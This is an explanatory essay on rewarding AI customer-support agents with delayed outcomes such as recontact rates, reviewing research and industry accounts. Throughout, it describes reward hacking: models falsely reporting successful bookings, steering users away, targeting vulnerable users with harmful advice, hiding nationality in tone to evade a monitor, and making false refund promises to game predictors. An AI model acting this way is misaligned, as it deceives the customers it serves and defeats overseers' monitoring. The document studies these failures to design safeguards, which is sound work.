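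Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, while real users object when they don't get what they need, which alerts developers to the hack. This is plausible for programmers, who usually respond to an edit within an hour, but less convincing for refunds, where customers may discover a problem days later or not at all. Cursor also caught the clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through users' complaints, and its account can only include the hacks it noticed.

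### Models that learned to manipulate users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the model admits it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it talked the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

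The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. A delayed signal might well have the same effect, because a traveller with no ticket will come back to complain but one who has decided to stay at home won't.

In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings for harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users from their background and encouraged harmful habits only in them. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before training. An agent rewarded when customers don't contact support again could similarly learn which customers give up easily and discourage only those. If they were 2% of customers, the overall recontact rate would fall by at most two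 percentage points, and a small survey would probably miss the cause. The company would have to survey some groups more heavily, such as customers writing in a second language.

The experiment used simulated users who gave immediate ratings, so it shows what kinds of gaming training can produce but not how often a support agent would learn them. Williams and colleagues argue that the root cause is imperfect feedback rather than their particular training method.

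### Longer horizons

Researchers at Google DeepMind give a reason to expect more hacking when training takes later rewards into account. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary but neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such strategies because it credits each step with the rewards that follow:

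ordinary training: maximize r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA: for each step, maximize that step's reward + an overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step is for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happened next. The model therefore learns to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the tone to decide. Training with MONA did not produce this behaviour.

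The hack reappeared when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and rewarded the rewriting step according to the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, although nobody was training it on the decision. Recontact is also an outcome-based reward, so a company that followed MONA strictly could not use it.

Another experiment varied the horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards counted in training. A simple agent on a grid earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one block. With a longer one, it was more likely to learn to put one block in front of the camera and then push in both. But when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

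Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues, who want evaluators to see outcomes. Farquhar's group accepts that hindsight can address flattery, which takes only one step, but thinks foresight combined with other safeguards will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. For today's models, they recommend more monitoring instead of MONA.

For support agents, the warning applies more to a long series of actions than to a long window, because the horizon is measured in steps rather than days. Telling a customer to "allow ten working days" is a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent, though an overseer who knew that refunds take three days would presumably disapprove. Multi-step hacks become possible when one agent handles several contacts. For example, it could offer every customer an optional callback, then record those who return as taking up the offer.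 Only the two steps together would keep the company from counting those customers as recontacts.

### Whether noise protects against hacks

One reply to these worries is that the weaknesses of delayed signals also slow the learning of hacks. An agent that takes months to learn that a courier lookup helps should also take months to learn a hack. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that each extra component in a reward gives the model something new to exploit. In some support of this reply, Williams and colleagues found that training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, though they expect this to change as training methods improve.

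The reply holds for small or complicated hacks, but large effects are much easier to detect through noise. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting the fall from 30% to 18% in the refund example takes about 200 conversations per version, compared with about 8,200 for a fall to 28%. If the agent already tells one customer in 50 to allow ten working days, 10,000 conversations about refunds contain 200 examples of it. The agent would therefore learn this hack long before most honest improvements, which tend to be small.

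Delay gives people time to intervene. If the company updates its agent every two weeks, staff can list the phrases that have become much more common since the last version and read the conversations that contain them. A company that speeds up learning by scoring individual replies loses some of this protection, because the agent can also learn to exploit the model that sets those scores.

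## Predicting the outcome, or keeping it as a check

A company that rewards recontact directly waits days for each label, and its agent may learn to discourage customers from contacting support again. One alternative is to train a second model to predict recontact from the conversation and use its prediction as the reward when the chat ends. Another is to train on some other fast reward and use real recontacts only to decide whether to release the new version.

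### Amazon's Value Profiler

Wen built a predictor of this kind at Amazon in 2020, called Value Profiler, by adapting GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It processes a support chat one token at a time. After each token, it predicts the customer's issue, the actions that will resolve it (such as a refund), and whether the customer will go the next 24 hours without contacting support again. Wen trained it on 90% of 1.6 million chats and tested it on the rest. Every token was labeled with its chat's final outcome, so the model learned to predict the outcome from any point in the conversation.

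With no information about the chat, the model correctly predicted whether a customer would contact support again 72% of the time, presumably because about 72% of customers didn't. After processing up to 512 tokens, it was correct 83% of the time.

Wen also had people review 60 of the model's apparent errors, 20 for each of the three tasks. In 47 of them, the reviewers found the prediction at least as fitting as the recorded label, and Wen concludes that the accuracy figures are too low. That is reasonable for the issue labels, which operators filled in by hand, but less convincing for recontact, where the label records whether the customer came back. A reviewer who agrees with the model that a customer should have been satisfied may have missed the same thing the model did.

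Value Profiler turns its predictions into a reward for each sentence:

reward = value after the sentence − value before it

For recontact, the value is the predicted chance that the customer does not contact support again. No issue or action is better than another, so for these the value measures how far the prediction has moved from the average over all chats. This value grows as the prediction becomes more certain, so a bot can earn a reward for asking a question that clarifies the problem.

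Wen tested these rewards on a tool that suggests replies to human operators. In 30 chats, Value Profiler ranked a different reply above the one the operator had accepted. Reviewers thought the operator's reply was better in 7, Value Profiler's was better in 4 and both were acceptable in the rest. In all 7 chats where they favoured the operator's reply, Value Profiler's choice hurried to a solution. In 30 other chats, the operator had rejected the top suggestion and Value Profiler moved the operator's own choice to the top. Reviewers preferred the new order in 19, but this sample was very unlikely to favour the old order because the operators had already rejected its top suggestion. Wen left reinforcement learning on these rewards to future work, so the paper doesn't show what an agent would learn from them.

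### What the rewards add up to

Here is how the recontact part of the reward might look in the running example, with invented predictions:

| Step | Predicted chance of no recontact | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 0.72 | |
| Customer asks where a refund is | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Agent asks for the order number | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| Agent replies, without checking, that the money is on its way | 0.84 | +0.23 |
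| Customer thanks the agent | 0.88 | +0.04 |

The rewards add up to 0.16, which is 0.88 − 0.72. This holds for any chat, because each prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

V₀ is the same for every chat, so the total depends only on the final prediction. Return decomposition adds a correction for the difference between the last prediction and the actual outcome, but Value Profiler doesn't, so the false promise keeps its +0.23 even when the customer writes again on day 3. Retraining the predictor wouldn't help, because its label covers only 24 hours and would record this chat as a success.

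An agent can't gain reward by upsetting a customer and then calming them down, because the fall and rise in the prediction cancel. This protection disappears if the company counts only the changes that follow the agent's own sentences. Suppose a curt reply leaves the prediction unchanged, the customer's angry answer lowers it by 0.20, and an apology raises it by 0.15. The agent would then receive a reward of +0.15 for an exchange that lowered the prediction by 0.05 overall.

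### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers also predict late outcomes from early ones, and they have worked out when this is valid. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction:

surrogate index = expected final outcome, given the early measures and what was known about the person beforehand

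Researchers estimate this relationship from past data that contain both the early measures and the final outcome. They then run an experiment, record only the early measures, and compare the average index between the two groups. The difference equals the effect on the final outcome under three conditions. In support, with the new version of an agent as the treatment, they are:

- **Unconfounded assignment.** Customers get the old or new version at random, or as good as random once the company accounts for what it knew about them.
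- **Surrogacy.** The early measures carry the whole effect of the new version on recontact. Among customers with the same early measures, those who had the new version are no more or less likely to write again.
- **Comparability.** The same early measures predict the same recontact rate in the experiment as in the past data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. Estimates based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters came close to the measured long-term effects. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the long-term data, because the index leaves out variation in the final outcome that is unrelated to the early measures.

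That is impressive, but those early measures were events in people's lives, which the programme couldn't produce just by writing them down. The closest equivalent in support would be whether the customer logged in within an hour, rather than the words of the chat. Athey and colleagues also show that the conditions can't be tested when the experiment lacks the final outcome, so a company has to wait for real recontacts at least some of the time.

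### A good predictor that points the wrong way

Suppose human operators gave customers a firm refund date only after checking the payment record. Of the customers who got a date, 10% wrote again, compared with 40% of the others. A predictor trained on these chats correctly learns that customers given a firm date are less likely to write again. A new version of the agent then gives dates to most customers without checking the record.

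| | Share of chats, old version | Share of chats, new version | Predicted recontact | Actual recontact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date given after a check | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Date given without a check | 0% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| No date | 60% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

For the old version, the predicted and actual rates are both 28%. For the new version, the predicted rate falls to 13% and the actual rate rises to 37%. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't rule out the paradox.

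*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together ensure a treatment does not worsen the outcome. A better surrogate must be associated with a better outcome, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate, and people with the same surrogate value must do no worse with the treatment than without it. The example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because among customers with a date, 37% write again under the new version, compared with 10% under the old one.

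Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If a researcher learns from informative advertisements that clicks lead to purchases, a clickbait advertisement will look like a success. They suggest adding another measure, such as time spent on the website. The company could add a measure of whether the agent looked up the payment record. But the agents in the old chats always checked before giving a date, so the predictor would have no evidence about dates given without a check. The company would have to collect chats with such dates or treat predictions about them as unreliable.

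Hidden differences between customers can cause the same error, a problem that *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes for online engagement and retention. Easy-going customers may be more likely both to thank the agent and to let an unsolved problem go. A predictor would learn that customers who say thanks are less likely to contact support again, and an agent would be rewarded for coaxing thanks out of everyone.

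Such reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product testing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. The exceptions mostly involved content quality, pricing and aggressive monetization. When Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group, that group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

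This is encouraging for companies that want to know early whether a new version is better, but a support reward is a harder case. Misleading answers are a quality problem, so support may resemble the exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that the relationship between early and late measures can break once people act on it. In their example, a platform finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Reinforcement learning would push the agent toward tricks like this with every update.

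### Optimizing against a learned reward

The main objection to a predicted reward is that the agent writes much of the predictor's input. Delayed signals are attractive because they come mostly from outside the transcript. If a model predicts recontact from the transcript alone, the agent can raise its score through what it writes, as it could with a judge. The predictor differs from a judge only in that it learned from past recontacts instead of being given written criteria.

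The resulting rewards can be odd, as Wen's examples show. One of the sentences that most increased the predicted chance of no recontact came from a customer who said it was too late for a phone call and offered to chat again the next day. That chat might have fallen outside the 24 hours or never happened, but either way an agent could be rewarded for suggesting "let's continue tomorrow". An operator's offer to connect the customer to the carrier got one of the largest penalties, although it may have been the right thing to do.

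The standard experiment on such rewards is by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The simplest case is a system that generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. For this case, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a pattern of this form:

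true reward = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K

K measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the starting model would usually write, and d₀, d₁ and d₂ depend on the reward model. If d₀ is 0, d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0.25, the true reward rises to 1 at K = 4 and falls back to 0 at K = 16, while the predicted reward keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, the true reward also rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted the curve.

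An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this happens. An agent has three possible replies to a question about a refund. The predictor's score for a reply is 0.6 times its true quality, plus 0.4 if the agent claims the refund has been sent.

| Reply | True quality | Predictor's score | Share before training | After mild training | After strong training |
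|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the record and reports it | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Gives a vague answer | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Falsely claims that the money has gone out | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Before training, the score correlates with quality, because the agent rarely makes the false claim and the honest reply scores higher than the vague one. Mild training mainly replaces vague replies with honest ones. Strong training then shifts the agent to the false claim, which scores highest. A company that tested the predictor only on old chats would miss this problem.

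An imperfect predictor doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is too high by the same amount for every reply still ranks the replies correctly. The errors matter when they favour replies that the agent can learn to produce. The paper cites an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which a changed prompt raised a model's score for matching reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying their vocabulary, without making the model more precise at finding defects.

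The company could retrain the predictor on repeat contacts from the latest version of the agent, so that it learns that false claims bring customers back. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such retraining slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. It also requires waiting for new labels, and prediction was supposed to avoid that delay. Alternatively, the company could give the predictor the payment record along with the chat, so that it can distinguish false claims from true ones. This seems better wherever such records exist.

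It is hard to know in advance how far training can safely go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often took the learned reward as given, without studying how much optimization the data behind it could support. For now, a company has to measure the real outcome to find out whether its agent has been trained past the point where that outcome starts to get worse.

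### Keeping the outcome as a check

The company can instead leave recontact out of training. It trains on a fast reward, gives the new version to a random group of customers, waits for the window to close, and releases the version only if recontact has not risen.

Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech come close to this. They trained their bank agent on how well evidence supported its claims, then compared versions on live customers and had experts review the conversations. Their release goal was to raise automation while keeping critical errors below 5% of reviewed conversations. They monitored repeat contact separately and considered it in the decision, but set no limit on it.

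Their experience also shows why a live test is necessary. One version had learned to follow the templates that human operators use. A judge model, tuned to agree with human annotators, preferred its answers to those of the final version in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. With live customers, the template-following version closed fewer conversations without an operator and made more critical errors than the final version.

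For Microsoft's support bot, Karampatziakis and colleagues had data on clicks on suggested topics, answers to "Did this solve your problem?", and requests for a human. They used the survey answer as the main reward. Clicks were plentiful but didn't matter to the business, so the team didn't optimize for clicks alone. They monitored requests for a human without rewarding or penalizing them.

Sajeev, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot*, describe how the part of the bot that recommends topics combined the two rewards:

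log(combined score) = λ × log(click score) + (1 − λ) × log(survey score)

The weight λ on clicks goes down once there are enough survey answers. For example, if customers click on a topic 40% of the time and 90% of those who answer the survey say it helped, the combined score is 0.60 with λ = 0.5 and 0.83 with λ = 0.1. A support company could similarly rely on a fast signal for new kinds of request, then give recontact more weight as labels arrive.

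In live tests, the trained parts of the bot raised the problem resolution rate by over 12% and cut requests for a human by over 4%, both in relative terms. The resolution rate comes from the same survey as the reward, so it is not an independent check. The fall in requests for a human is better evidence, although some customers may have given up without asking for one.

Microsoft also had some success with a predicted reward. Training on real survey answers plus predicted answers for customers who had skipped the survey gave better results on held-out data than training on the real answers alone. This may have worked partly because the bot chose from prepared solutions and questions, so it could not write a reassuring lie and had little opportunity to exploit the predictor's errors.

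Karampatziakis and colleagues advise caution about letting such a system retrain itself. They suggest first testing one trained model against the existing system, then testing the self-updating loop on its own share of customers. They also set some rules that the learning system could not override, such as requiring the bot to comply when a customer asked for a human. Such a rule prevents an agent from lowering its recontact rate by refusing to hand off, whatever the reward.

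### Intercom's Apex models

Intercom has probably come closest to training a support agent on resolution at scale. *Announcing Fin Apex* (March 2026) introduced Apex 1.0, a model that took over nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%. VentureBeat reported that Apex resolved an average of 73.1% of conversations in Intercom's benchmarks, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that it was trained with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes".

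Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, gave the most detailed account of such a reward a month earlier on the podcast Chain of Thought. He said the company had built a "resolution model" to stand in for the signal it gets from real customers. The reward combines this model's score with terms for length and the use of bullet points, and with the judgments of other language models. Training is offline, so live customers don't supply the reward directly. In the terms used here, this is a predicted reward combined with a check.

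The check is a live test of every candidate. It counts both confirmed resolutions and those that Fin assumes from the customer's silence, which Reid calls "hard" and "soft" respectively. Hard resolutions occur at roughly 30–40% of the rate of soft ones. Reid wants soft resolutions to rise without hard ones falling, and the ratio between them to stay about the same, to avoid building "a deflection machine".

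For example, suppose the current version gets 500 soft and 175 hard resolutions from 1,000 conversations. A candidate with 560 soft and 196 hard keeps the ratio of hard to soft at 35% and passes. A candidate with 580 soft and 160 hard has more resolutions in total (740 compared with 675), but its ratio is 28%. It has probably made more customers leave without helping them, so it fails.

This is a sensible guard against agents that wear customers down. It does much less against false reassurance, because a customer who believes a refund is coming will say thanks, which counts as a hard resolution. Reid also reports that slower replies lead to more hard resolutions, perhaps because customers think the bot has done more work. If so, the measure can rise without the answers improving. A longer answer may also look better in a test only because it takes longer to arrive.

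Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. But none of these accounts defines the reward for either Apex model, or explains how Intercom trained the resolution model, how accurate it is, how much weight it has, or whether a customer's return days later counts against the earlier answer. Reid spoke before Apex 1.0 launched, when Fin still used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for its main answers, so the reward for Apex may differ. It is therefore unclear whether the Apex models learned from any delayed outcome other than a customer's silence after an answer.

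### Raw reward, predicted reward or check

| | Recontact as the reward | Predicted recontact as the reward | Fast reward, recontact as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 26 updates a year with a seven-day window | A score for each sentence during the chat, but the predictor needs fresh labels | Fast training, then about two weeks for each live test |
| Validity | Real events, but silent failures count as successes | Good near the old data, worse as the agent changes | Real events for a whole version, with no information about single replies |
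| Exposure to gaming | The agent has to influence what customers do later | The agent only has to write what the predictor associates with success | The agent can game the fast reward, and the check catches this only if recontact rises |

The main advantage of predicted recontact is that it gives credit to individual sentences. But it is the easiest signal to game, unless the predictor also has records that the agent can't alter. It is therefore more useful for finding conversations that people should read than as the only reward.

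The check gives much less information, since it produces only one result per version. If recontact rises, the company knows that something is wrong but not which replies caused the problem. However, the check doesn't reward the agent for postponing or discouraging contact. A version might still do so by accident or because the fast reward encourages it, but training wouldn't consistently reinforce that behavior. The check also works with a slow signal, because the company needs the result only once per release.

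How well the check works depends on the fast reward. If the company trains on customer ratings, many versions will fail the check, and each failed test takes about two weeks. A reward based on claims that the company can verify, like T-Tech's, should lead to fewer failed tests.

### Selecting on the check

A company that tests many versions of an agent and keeps those with the lowest recontact rates is also optimizing for low recontact, even though the agent is never trained on that signal. This selection has some of the same effects as training, and it can mislead the company in two ways.

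One problem is that the version with the lowest recontact rate may just be lucky. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recontact rate of 28%, and the company tests each on 4,000 conversations. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so the best of the 20 will on average appear about 1.3 points better than it is. The company would report a rate of 26.7% and see 28% after the release. Stoianov and colleagues warn of a similar problem with their offline benchmark, which they used repeatedly to choose rewards and versions. Testing only the winner again on new conversations corrects for luck.

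A fresh test doesn't help if the winner really does lower the count by gaming it. Suppose one of the 20 versions happens to tell customers with missing refunds to allow ten working days. In the earlier refund example, that sentence cut seven-day recontact from 30% to 18%. If 40% of conversations are about such refunds, the version's overall rate falls by 4.8 points, which is probably more than any real improvement among the other 19. The company would select it, and a second test with the same window would confirm the choice.

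Selection still applies much less optimization pressure than training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that when a system picks the best of n replies from one model, the pressure in the formula above grows only with the logarithm of n. By analogy, testing 400 versions instead of 20 would only double the pressure. But if each round starts from the previous round's winner, the pressure adds up, so ten rounds of 20 versions would apply ten times as much as one round.

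The best protection is to keep some measure out of the selection. The company could follow the selected version for 30 days instead of seven, check its promises against payment records, or survey a random sample of customers who didn't write again. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are very valuable. A support company could keep a small random group of customers on an old version for several months. If the old version has a clearly higher seven-day recontact rate but the same rate over 60 days, the newer versions probably only postpone contact.
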